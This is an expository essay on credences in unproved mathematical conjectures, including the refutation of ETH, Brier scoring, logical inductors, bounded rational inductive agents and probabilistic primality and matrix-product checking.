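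If ETH implies X, then learning that ETH is false can never raise a coherent credence in X, and usually lowers it. Williams gave 0.80 to P ≠ NP and 0.70 to ETH, which implies it. That leaves 0.10 for the case where P ≠ NP but ETH is false, out of a total of 0.30 for ETH being false. If he learned that ETH was false and updated coherently, his credence in P ≠ NP would fall from 0.80 to 0.10 / 0.30, or one third.

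It would be a mistake to adopt that figure today, because we know which algorithm refuted ETH as well as the fact that ETH is false. The algorithm's running time is still far greater than any fixed power of n. It also doesn't improve the best algorithms for many other hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, because rewriting those problems as 3-SAT adds too many variables. If P equalled NP, we might have expected a larger improvement. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, but he still thinks that settling P versus NP needs new techniques that AI will not find on its own.

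### The evidence for an unproved conjecture

Nobody had come close to proving ETH, so belief in it depended on other kinds of evidence. The most obvious was that many people had looked for much faster algorithms and failed. How strongly these failures support the hypothesis depends on whether they were independent.

Suppose a theorist starts with a credence of 0.5 in ETH and thinks that, if it is false, each serious attempt to refute it has a 5 per cent chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that fifty of them all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08, when ETH is false, and 1 when it is true. After fifty failures, the theorist's credence should be 1 / 1.08, or about 0.93.

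Now suppose the theorist also thinks that, if ETH is false, there is an even chance that all the attempts share a limitation that makes them fail. The chance of fifty failures when ETH is false is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.08, or 0.54, and the theorist's credence in ETH rises only to 0.65. Further failures of the same kind could not raise it above two thirds.

Vyas and Williams (2020), in *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, noted that all known approaches to k-SAT (backtracking, local search and a method based on polynomials) gave a running time of the same form, with a saving over 2ⁿ that shrinks in proportion to 1/k. Some researchers had taken this agreement as a reason to propose an even stronger hypothesis, that no algorithm could do substantially better. It was reasonable to suspect a real barrier when three such different methods reached the same limit, but the 2026 algorithm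 refutes the stronger hypothesis as well, which shows that the limit came from the methods.

Williams has tried to disprove SETH in several ways. In 2003 he tried to turn the satisfiability problem into a search for triangles in a network, but links between pairs of points could not encode enough information. In 2010 he tried polynomials and the fast Fourier transform, and in 2013 a search for pairs of lists like those in the table above. All three attempts failed but led to important results on other problems. He told Peterman that whether SETH was true had become almost irrelevant to him, because believing it false gave him good ideas.

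Few people who believe a conjecture spend years trying to refute it, so its survival can seem to confirm it even though hardly anyone has tested it. This may have happened with the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's claim about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that people's belief in the conjecture had probably limited their progress.

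A conjecture's consequences are another source of evidence. Gasarch thought the best reason to believe P ≠ NP was that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would yield one for every problem in NP, so researchers working on thousands of different problems have all been testing the same claim. In his note of about 2024, he regretted that he knew of no comparable theorem to support ETH or two similar conjectures about everyday problems. These were that finding three numbers that sum to 0 in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points takes about n³. All three conjectures failed. Anthropic has since found an algorithm that solves the first of these problems in about n^1.9992 steps, and one that solves the second in about n^2.9995 when distances are whole numbers.

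SETH has many consequences, and Williams called it a convenient worldview because it explained why several textbook algorithms had resisted improvement. That resistance was some evidence for SETH, since a faster algorithm for any of those problems would have refuted it. But an abstract for the Institute for Advanced Study's *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems* points out that if ETH and SETH are false, that would also have many consequences and give a unified picture. Williams recalls Impagliazzo insisting that SETH had deliberately been called a hypothesis rather than a conjecture, to make people think about a claim at the edge of their understanding.

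Researchers also argued by analogy. Williams noted that the obvious algorithm for Subset Sum, the problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a target, takes 2ⁿ steps, but a clever one takes only 2^(n/2). He saw no good reason why satisfiability should be different. The argument was weak because people can choose whichever analogies favour their view, as Fortnow's objection about cherry-picking suggests.

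Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, defended relying on evidence short of proof. He argued that a science can be too sceptical, and that ignoring such evidence would not help anyone discover the truth about computation. He agreed with Aaronson that other sciences would already have declared P ≠ NP a law of nature. Others preferred to withhold judgment, including Dick Lipton, whom Aaronson names in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* as an accomplished theorist who did so publicly.

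Barak's argument still holds despite the failure of ETH, since scientists also sometimes have to abandon well-supported laws. But the comparison with physics should make people more cautious about hypotheses like ETH. A physicist can test a law under many conditions and make them as severe as possible, but ETH is a claim about every possible algorithm, and researchers could test it only against the algorithms people had thought of.

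### Scoring a credence

The *Brier score* measures how far a credence was from the truth. It is the square of the difference between the credence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score is better. Williams's credence of 0.70 in ETH scores:

(0.70 − 0)² = 0.49

Someone who had no idea and said 0.5 would have scored 0.25, and someone who said 0.99 would have scored 0.98. Under this rule, people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Given his belief of 0.7, Williams could expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.90 would have given him a worse expected score of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

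A poor score on one claim doesn't show that the credence was unreasonable. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, 70 per cent of the claims to which they give a credence of 0.70 turn out to be true. The other 30 per cent are false, and ETH could easily be one of them. Suppose a forecaster is either calibrated or so overconfident that only half of their 0.70 claims are true. The probability that one such claim is false is 0.3 if they are calibrated and 0.5 if they are overconfident, so one failure multiplies the odds of overconfidence by only 5/3.

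The same failure would be much more damaging to someone who had been nearly certain. If only 80 per cent of the claims a forecaster rates at 0.99 are true, such a claim is 20 times as likely to fail as it would be with perfect calibration. Many theorists may have been that confident in ETH, but they did not publish numbers, so nobody can score them. Williams did publish his, and his credence of 0.25 in SETH scored a respectable 0.06. The two results are not independent, though, because the failure of ETH guaranteed the failure of SETH.

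### Other conjectures settled in 2026

Testing calibration requires many claims, and an unusual number have been resolved in 2026. Some turned out as most experts expected. An AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis in November, and Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. But ETH, the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture in algebra turned out to be false, contrary to what most experts expected. The Jacobian conjecture failed in July, when a counterexample found with AI showed that it is false in three or more dimensions. Gasarch counted himself right on one of four hardness assumptions, the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI proved.

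Sometimes people had not considered the eventual answer. In October 2026 OpenAI showed how to multiply two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps. Gasarch expected that somebody would either improve on this or fail to for long enough that he would start to suspect 2.25 was the best possible exponent. Within weeks, OpenAI proved that it was, for a standard type of computation. In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch admits that it never occurred to him that anyone would prove this. A Brier score cannot capture this kind of oversight, because he never assigned the outcome a probability.

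Forecasts of when conjectures would be solved did badly too. In *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, Lipton (2019) discussed Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette's study of 144 conjectures. Their best model gave each open conjecture a 1 per cent chance of being solved in any year, or about 10 per cent in a decade, although they doubted that the data supported a firm conclusion. The model assumed a steady rate estimated from human work, so it could not predict that OpenAI would release solutions to 372 major open problems in a single night in October 2026, as Fortnow reports in *Open No More* (2026).

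The conjectures that AI has settled are not a random sample, so counting the successes and failures of 2026 is not a sound way to measure how reliable expert opinion is. Fortnow notes that AI solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it was given, and the ones it solved may differ systematically from the rest. A false conjecture is sometimes easier to settle than a true one, because a single counterexample is enough. In a companion paper quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom wrote that his surprise at the unit distance result lessened when he learned that it was a disproof.

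Counting only settled conjectures could make well-calibrated experts look overconfident. Suppose experts give a credence of 0.9 to each of 100 conjectures and are perfectly calibrated, so that 90 are true and 10 are false. If AI proves 10 per cent of the true ones and refutes half of the false ones, it settles 9 true conjectures and 5 false ones. More than a third of the settled conjectures would then be false, although only a tenth of the full set is. Older records have a similar problem. AI Impacts warns in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it.

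The bias is especially strong for claims that a problem is hard, because one fast enough algorithm can refute such a claim, while a proof has to rule out all of them. A proof of ETH would also settle P versus NP, which is still open, so if anyone was going to settle ETH in 2026, it was almost certain to be by refutation. A fairer test would take a list of credences published in advance, such as Williams's, and wait until most of the claims on it had been settled, because the score on the first few depends partly on which answers are easiest to find.

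## The logical inductor, an algorithm that prices unproved statements

Ryan Williams published credences in a few claims. A program that reasons about mathematics would need a credence for any sentence it might have to assess, and no program can give coherent credences to all of them. The logical inductor, which Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, therefore doesn't have to be coherent on any particular day. It treats credences as market prices, which improve as more proofs become available.

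### Why no program is coherent about arithmetic

Suppose a program C took any sentence of arithmetic and returned a credence, and that its credences were coherent and assigned credence 1 to the Peano axioms. We could then write a program D that runs C on the sentence "D outputs 1" and outputs 0 if the credence is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise.

D always stops, and Peano arithmetic can prove the output of any program that stops, because a step-by-step record of the run amounts to a proof. If D outputs 1, then "D outputs 1" is a theorem and its coherent credence is 1, but C must have returned 0.5 or less. If D outputs 0, Peano arithmetic refutes the sentence and its coherent credence is 0, but C must have returned more than 0.5. C is incoherent in both cases, so no such program exists. The same argument applies to any consistent formal system that can describe what programs do.

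The argument doesn't rule out credences that change from day to day, because D can use only the credences from some fixed day, and later credences can reflect D's output. Researchers therefore looked for programs whose credences approach coherence as the programs run longer.

That alone is not enough, because a program could give every sentence a credence of 0, search for proofs, and raise a sentence's credence to 1 when it found a proof. It would eventually assign 1 to every theorem but would be useless to anyone who needs a credence before the proof arrives. Even a program that is fully coherent in the limit could give a credence of 1 to both "this calculation yields 0" and "this calculation yields 1" until the calculation finished.

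Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 conditions that earlier writers had wanted credences in unproved statements to meet. They designed their method to meet two of them: a program can compute the credences, and nobody can exploit them in practice. They then proved that ten others follow. One condition they had to give up was that credence in a general claim should approach 1 as the reasoner sees all its instances confirmed. No computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit.

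### Prices, traders and exploitation

The method starts from a *deductive process*, which lists the sentences proved so far at each step of a computation. These steps are called days. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

Each day, the algorithm assigns every sentence a price between 0 and 1, which serves as the credence in that sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A *trader* is a program that produces, for each day, a rule for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at any given prices. The rule must be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices changes the trades only slightly. A trader is *efficient* if the time it takes to write the rule for day n is at most some fixed power of n.

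In one example from the paper, "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) costs 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of the first, sells three of the second and sells one of the third, for a net cost of $2.47. The result depends on which sentences are true:

| | Value of the shares | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
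| 1 + 1 = 2, and Goldbach's conjecture is true | $3 | +$0.53 |
| 1 + 1 = 2, and Goldbach's conjecture is false | $4 | +$1.53 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2, and Goldbach's conjecture is true | −$4 | −$6.47 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2, and Goldbach's conjecture is false | −$3 | −$5.47 |

All four rows count in assessing the trader until the deductive process lists "1 + 1 = 2". After that, only the top two count. In general, a possibility counts until the listed sentences rule it out by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". This is close to Hacking's notion of what is possible for a person, with the list of proved sentences in place of the person's knowledge.

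A trader *exploits* the prices if, across all days and all the possibilities still open on each, its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the prices. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, describes the criterion as a weak version of the rule against Dutch books. An efficient bookmaker may win some money from a logical inductor, but cannot win unlimited money without risking unlimited losses.

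Suppose the price of φ is 0.5 and the price of not-φ is 0.7. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.20. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the trader owes $1 and keeps 20 cents. If the prices never changed, the trader could repeat this every day and gain money without limit or risk, so the prices would fail the criterion even if nobody ever proved or refuted φ.

In a continuous version of this strategy, the trader sells s − 1 shares of each sentence, where s is the sum of the two prices. If s is below 1, the trader buys 1 − s shares of each instead. Either way the trader gains (s − 1)², whichever sentence is true. At a sum of 1.20 this is 4 cents a day. Since the total gain must stay below some limit, s has to approach 1, but the criterion doesn't limit how long this takes. If the sum stayed at 1.20 for a million days and then fell to 1, the trader who sells one share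 of each sentence each day would gain $200,000, and the prices could still come from a logical inductor.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that produces such prices for any deductive process. Each day, the algorithm combines efficient traders into one large trader and looks for prices at which that trader cannot profit.

When there is only one sentence to price, this means finding a price at which purchases and sales cancel. Suppose that at price p one trader buys 0.5 × (0.8 − p) shares and another buys 0.25 × (0.2 − p), where a negative number means selling. At a price of 0.6 the first buys 0.1 shares and the second sells 0.1, so the large trader does nothing. This price is closer to 0.8 than to 0.2 because the first trader has more weight.

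To price many sentences at once, the proof uses a rule that adjusts a list of prices. The rule adds to each price the number of shares the large trader would buy at those prices, then raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1. Because the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the large trader buys shares in a sentence only if they already cost $1 and sells them only if they cost nothing, so neither trade can make a profit.

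The algorithm finds an approximate solution by brute force. It goes through lists of fractions until it reaches one at which the large trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever is true. These gains total less than $1 over all time.

The theorem applies only because the trading rules are continuous. The sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 0.5" shows why this matters. If a trader could buy at every price below 0.5 and sell at every other price, no price would stop the trading. A continuous rule that buys at low prices and sells at high ones has some price at which it does neither. With one such sentence for each day, the prices approach 0.5, and no efficient trader can reliably predict which side of 0.5 a price will fall on.

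The algorithm also gives each trader within the large trader a fixed budget, to limit the losses it can cause. Without one, a trader might make a profit on 10 shares, then risk 100, then 1,000, with no limit on its possible losses. Suppose that, in some outcome not yet ruled out, a trader with a budget of $1 has already gained $1 and would lose $8 on today's trade. It can lose only $2, so the algorithm shrinks the trade to a quarter of its size. The budget doesn't change the trades of a trader that would never have exceeded it.

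To cover every efficient trader, the algorithm lists all pairs of a program and a time limit, and stops any program that exceeds its limit. Trader k joins on day k. The large trader includes one copy of trader k for each whole-dollar budget b and multiplies that copy's trades by 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, so all the copies together can never lose more than $2.

If an efficient trader could exploit the prices, some copy of it would make unlimited gains, and the large trader would receive a fixed fraction of those gains while losing at most $2 on everything else. But the large trader never gains more than $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

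### What the prices learn

To prove that the prices have some property, one usually describes a trader that could make unlimited money if they lacked it. For example, the price of each sentence converges to a limit, because if it kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one, gaining 20 cents each time.

The limiting prices are coherent. Theorems have a limiting price of 1, and refutable sentences have a limiting price of 0. If the formal system proves that sentences A and B are not both true, the limiting price of "A or B" is the sum of their limiting prices.

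Sentences that the system can neither prove nor refute have limiting prices strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of such a sentence fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on, eventually owning any number of shares for at most $1 in total. Since the system never refutes the sentence, all of the shares could still pay out.

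Prices can also rise before proofs arrive. If an efficient program can write out a sequence of theorems, one for each day, then the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. For example, suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the formal system cannot prove this in general. Running the program on input n proves that its output for n is 0, 1 or 2, but the run may finish long after day n. For large n, the price of this statement is close to 1 by day n, even if the run is far from finished. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who after verifying enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas could trust new ones without waiting for a proof. The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" also come to add up to about 1, even while nobody can tell which is true.

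The *calibration* result also concerns a sequence with one sentence for each day, where an efficient program can write out the sentences and the formal system can prove or disprove each one. If that day's sentence has a price between, say, 0.75 and 0.85 on infinitely many days, and the proportion of true sentences on those days converges, it converges to a number in that range.

The condition that the proportion converges is necessary. For example, sentences could come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with all the sentences in a block true if a remote digit of π chosen for that block is even, and false if it is odd. If nobody can predict the digits, the right price for each sentence is 0.5. But each block contains at least 90 per cent of all the sentences so far, so the proportion of sentences priced at 0.5 that have been true is at least 90 per cent after a true block and at most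 10 per cent after a false one.

For the digits of π themselves, the result depends on an assumption. Let the nth sentence be the claim that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the digit's position grows so fast with n that no efficient trader can compute the digit by day n. Assume that sevens make up 10 per cent of any infinite selection of these digits that an efficient trader could pick out in advance. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents. If the price were 7 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy on those days and receive an average of 10 cents a share once the digits were computed. The same applies to each of the other nine digits. After the deductive process settles a digit, the price of its sentence moves to $0 or $1.

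This justifies the credence of 0.1 that seemed natural for Savage's bettor, provided that the digits of π look random. Yuan pointed out in 2016 that this was far from proved, since it was not even known whether the ten digits occur equally often.

Some programs run forever although the formal system cannot prove that they do. For such a program, the price of "this program stops" settles somewhere above 0, but the price on day n of "this program stops within f(n) steps" approaches 0 for every computable function f, even one that grows extremely fast. For practical purposes, this is nearly as good as knowing that the program never stops. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that the inductor's current prices come to agree with the prices it expects to set later, which matters for agents that have to trust their successors.

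### Old evidence and late traders

A logical inductor can represent the kind of discovery that Garber attributed to Einstein, because the sentence "H entails E" has its own price, which can be below 1 until someone proves it. In a comment on Yuan's post, David Corfield, who has written a book on the philosophy of mathematics, gives a mathematical example. Someone has worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off and has a credence of 0.5 that it is correct. They then learn that when the cone's height is 0, the formula gives the area of a flat ring, which they already know. A correct formula must give this area, and beforehand they had a credence of 0.1 that the formula was wrong but would still give it. Their credence in the formula should therefore rise to 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83.

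But the problem of old evidence arises again for the traders. Once the deductive process has proved a sentence and its price has reached $1, a share costs as much as it pays out. A trader that joins later earns nothing from that sentence, even if its method would have predicted the sentence perfectly.

Suppose two traders use different but equally good methods, and both methods correctly predict the same ten sentences. The first trader starts with $1 and stakes all its money on each sentence in turn, at 50 cents. Its money doubles ten times, to $1,024. The second trader joins with $1 after all ten sentences are settled. When the two methods next disagree, the first trader can bet about a thousand times as much as the second, even though both methods predicted the ten sentences equally well.

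A late trader can still use old results. Its program may search everything proved so far for a pattern, then use that pattern to trade on unsettled sentences. For this reason Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors solve the problem of old evidence in a weak sense. But the algorithm finds new theories only by running through every efficient program. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a conference version of their work, says it is unclear whether logical inductors take advantage of old evidence.

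Giving newcomers full credit for the past would make cheating possible. Demski, in *Problem of Old Evidence*, imagines a physicist, Dr. Bad, whose theory of gravity is just a list of every observation of the planets so far. If people judge theories on past data alone, this theory does at least as well as Einstein's. Counting only predictions made in advance exposes Dr. Bad, but it also denies Einstein any credit for explaining the known anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

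The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has defended one answer, a *simplicity prior*, which is an initial credence that halves with each extra bit in a hypothesis's description. Suppose Dr. Bad adds a list of 20 yes-or-no observations to the theory, and a rival theory gives each of them a probability of 0.5. The list makes the data 2²⁰ times as probable as on the rival theory, but its 20 extra bits lower the initial credence by the same factor, so Dr. Bad gains nothing by adding it. The Mercury data still count fully in favor of Einstein's short theory.

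Demski argues that this answer fails for mathematical facts, because a short program can generate an endless sequence of them. Someone could propose a theory of the prime numbers whose code contains a standard method for calculating them. If that method takes 300 bits, it lowers the theory's initial credence by a factor of 2³⁰⁰. But if a rival theory gives a probability of 0.5 to each of 1,000 yes-or-no facts about the sequence, the theory containing the method gives those facts a joint probability 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times higher. The simplicity prior therefore does little to prevent this cheating, even though the theory explains nothing about the primes that mathematicians didn't already know.

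A simplicity prior also doesn't help in judging people, because they have no description length. If a forecasting website rewarded predictions of past events, newcomers could claim that they would have predicted everything correctly and overtake users who had risked being wrong.

Demski also discusses a puzzle from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, in which knowing more makes it harder to learn. Two reasoners want to know whether every number has some property. The weaker one has to look up each case, so each success is a surprise and counts as evidence for the general claim. The stronger one can deduce the easy cases immediately and was certain of them from the start, so they give it no evidence. It has to check harder cases, which takes more work, to reach the same confidence. The usual Bayesian answer to old evidence is to imagine that every hypothesis was there from the beginning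 and score each one on all the data. That doesn't help here, because the stronger reasoner was never in doubt about the easy cases.

Given these difficulties, paying traders only for sentences that are still open seems a reasonable rule, since it protects the prices from Dr. Bad without anyone having to judge which theories are deep. But it also means that a good new theory takes longer to influence the prices. In mathematics this delay is often short, because a computer can quickly produce more cases to test a new idea. It is much longer for a theory like Einstein's, whose best evidence was a single known anomaly. Demski thinks the real gap is the lack of principles for a thinker who can consider only finitely many hypotheses at once and keeps inventing new ones.

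### Running time, deadlines and the choice of traders

The algorithm is far too slow to use. Even if it tried only whole-cent prices from $0 to $1, it would have 101¹⁰, or about 10²⁰, lists of prices to search for ten sentences. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory also gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task.

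Users also can't direct the algorithm to a particular question, so someone who cares about Goldbach's conjecture has to wait while it assigns probabilities to everything else. For Savage's bet, logical induction supplies the credence of 0.1 but doesn't determine whether computing the digit is worth the effort.

A more basic objection is that the criterion guarantees nothing about any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor is still one after its prices are changed on finitely many days. Every price could be 0 for the first million days, and the sequence would still meet the criterion. The criterion alone therefore gives no guidance on what credence to have in P ≠ NP today.

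The algorithm limits what each trader can win, but the limit is enormous. Since the large trader gains less than $1 and loses at most $2 on its other members, trader number k with a budget of b dollars gains less than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. For trader number 100 with a budget of $1, this is about $7.6 × 10³⁰. If that trader sells φ and not-φ for a total of $1.20, it could repeat the trade more than 10³¹ times under this limit before the prices have to improve.

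There is also no general way to compute how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any theorem and any level below 1, such as 0.99, and name a day after which the theorem's price would always stay above that level. We could then find out whether an arbitrary sentence has a proof by running two searches at once. One looks for a proof. The other looks for a level at which the price is at or below that level on some day after the one the program names for it. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If it isn't, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can determine for every sentence whether it has a proof, so the supposed program can't exist.

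The prices also depend on which traders the algorithm includes. Garrabrant and colleagues chose traders whose running time is bounded by a power of n, partly because this class is mathematically convenient. They note that the same method works with faster, simpler traders, although the algorithm then learns less. An opponent outside the chosen class may still make unlimited money. For example, someone with enough computing power to calculate each digit of π before the sentence about it is settled could keep buying bets on the correct digit for 10 cents each. A logical inductor therefore protects the person who sells bets on theorems only against opponents with limited computing power.

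This dependence seems unavoidable and not very damaging. Whether a sequence looks random depends on how much computing power an observer has, so a theory of limited thinkers has to specify their limits. The lack of any guarantee for a given day is more serious, because anyone who acts on a credence has to act on a particular day.

Garrabrant and colleagues accept most of these criticisms. They compare their algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which weighs every computable hypothesis about a stream of data by its simplicity. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, but practical methods that combine the advice of many predictors work on the same principle. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a version of logical induction with a few simple traders and approximate prices might work well in a narrow field, but they say nobody had yet tested this.

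### Bounded rational inductive agents

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) answers some of the objections by replacing prices for sentences with choices. The agent faces a series of decisions. In each round it picks an option, estimates the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the actual reward. It compares itself with a set of *hypotheses*, each of which recommends an option and promises a specific reward.

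A *bounded rational inductive agent* must meet two conditions. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it repeatedly by following its recommendation. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the total reward from those tests falls short of the total promised by an amount that grows without limit.

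Suppose that in each round the agent chooses between a remote binary digit of π, worth 0 or 1, and a sure payment that varies by round. If the digits look random to the agent, a hypothesis that always recommends the digit and promises 0.7 will promise 700 over 1,000 tests but earn only about 500. The shortfall keeps growing with more tests, so the agent may ignore this hypothesis. A hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49 will also earn about 500, which is more than the 490 it promised. The agent cannot keep rejecting it, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.49.

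The same reasoning applies to promises still closer to 0.5, such as 0.499, and to a hypothesis that recommends the sure payment and promises exactly its amount. In the long run, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least the larger of 0.5 and the sure payment. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn that much on average. So in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds, it must take the digit when the payment is below 0.5 and the payment when it is above 0.5.

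Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The highest bidder pays its bid, the agent follows its recommendation, and the bidder receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis number i in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so it can always afford to be tested again. But the total allowance per round shrinks towards 0, so the allowances don't make the agent's estimates too high in the long run.

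This is a substantial improvement in running time. For example, if each hypothesis takes about t² steps in round t, the agent needs about t² steps multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that, except in trivial cases, no such agent can run within the same time limit as the hypotheses it covers.

Using a logical inductor to make decisions is difficult because it requires knowing what would have happened after the choices not made. A bounded rational inductive agent also avoids this difficulty, because it learns only from rewards it has received. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew its choice and both rewards in advance would always prefer the option it was not going to choose, which is a contradiction. A bounded rational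 inductive agent gets 0 whenever it takes the second option, so it learns to take the first in nearly every round.

Its guarantees still hold only in the long run and depend on the chosen set of hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues reply that no theory of limited reasoning could determine the odds at which people should bet on Goldbach's conjecture, so a theory of learning over many decisions is the most anyone can expect. They don't prove this, but it fits the result that no program can compute how long to wait for a theorem's price. They also leave open whether stronger conditions could make the agent's estimates coherent in the way a logical inductor's prices are.

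*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, suggests using logical induction when one AI agent deals with another whose program it can read. Some simple agents cooperate only if they can prove, within a fixed limit, that the other will cooperate too, so they treat a program that will almost certainly cooperate the same as one they know nothing about. A logical inductor could instead assign a price to "the other program cooperates" and revise it while the search for a proof continues. But the known guarantees apply to long sequences of sentences, so they would help an agent that meets thousands of similar programs much more than one that must decide now about a single unfamiliar program.

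## A program that has passed its tests but has not been proved correct

Someone who has to decide now whether to trust a program usually runs it on some inputs and checks the results. How much confidence a run of successes justifies depends on what else they know. Tests for prime numbers are a clear example, because mathematicians have proved how often such a test can go wrong.

### Error bounds and credences

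Encryption software needs large random primes. To find one, it picks random odd numbers, often 1,024 bits (about 300 decimal digits) long, and tests them until one passes. It usually uses the Miller–Rabin test, which repeats a short calculation with a new random number in each round. A prime always passes, as in the Solovay–Strassen test. A composite number, which is a product of smaller numbers, passes each round with a probability of at most 1/4, compared with at most 1/2 in Solovay–Strassen.

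The figure of 1/4 is an *error bound*. It holds for every composite number, and its probability comes from the test's random choices. Barak, in *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique*, contrasts this frequentist probability, which is how often something happens over repeated trials, with Bayesian probability, which is a degree of belief about the case at hand. Someone testing a particular number wants a degree of belief that it is prime, which the error bound alone does not give.

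They also need to know how common primes are. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 1,024-bit numbers, ln x is about 710. Excluding even numbers doubles the proportion, so the probability that a random odd number of this length is prime is about 0.0028.

Suppose every composite passes a round with the full probability of 1/4. Out of 10,000 random odd numbers, about 28 are primes, which all pass. The other 9,972 are composite, and about 2,493 of them pass as well. After one passed round, the credence that the number is composite is therefore 2,493 / 2,521, or 98.9 per cent. More rounds reduce it:

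| Rounds passed | Highest chance that a composite passes them all | Highest credence that the number is composite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 98.9% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 0.03% |

After five rounds, someone who mistook the error bound for a credence would be 99.9 per cent sure that the number was prime, when the worst-case figures justify only 74 per cent.

Typical composites are much easier to detect. Ivan Damgård, Peter Landrock and Carl Pomerance proved in 1993 that a random odd 1,024-bit number that passes a single round has less than one chance in a trillion of being composite. But that result and the figure of 0.0028 apply only to random numbers. A stranger who supplies the number may have built it to pass as often as possible, and then only the bound of 1/4 can be relied on. Running 50 rounds brings that bound below 10⁻³⁰, which leaves little doubt for anyone who was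 not already almost certain that the number was composite. Some slower methods prove that a number is prime, but, as with Savage's digit of π, the extra certainty may not be worth the computing time.

### Checking a single answer

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan applied random testing to the output of programs. Their *program checker* takes a program and an input, runs the program on that input and perhaps on others, and accepts or rejects the answer. The checker must almost always accept if the program is right on every input, and almost always reject if the answer to this input is wrong, regardless of what the program does on other inputs. Blum and Kannan also required the checker's own work to take less time than the fastest known way of solving the problem, so that it could not just solve the problem again.

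Rūsiņš Freivalds had found a good example in the 1970s. Suppose a program multiplies two n-by-n matrices, A and B, and outputs C. To check that C = AB:

1. Toss a coin for each entry of a list r of n numbers, making it 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if the two answers are the same.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program's output C has 51 instead of 50. If r is (0, 1), then Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), while Cr is (22, 51), so the check fails. If r is (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and the check misses the error. The check finds this error whenever the second entry of r is 1, which is half the time.

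A wrong product passes the check at most half the time. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry d, say in column j. If the other entries of r stay fixed, changing the jth from 0 to 1 changes the entry of (AB − C)r in the same row as d by d, so that entry cannot be 0 both times. The check therefore detects the error for at least one of the two equally likely values of the jth entry.

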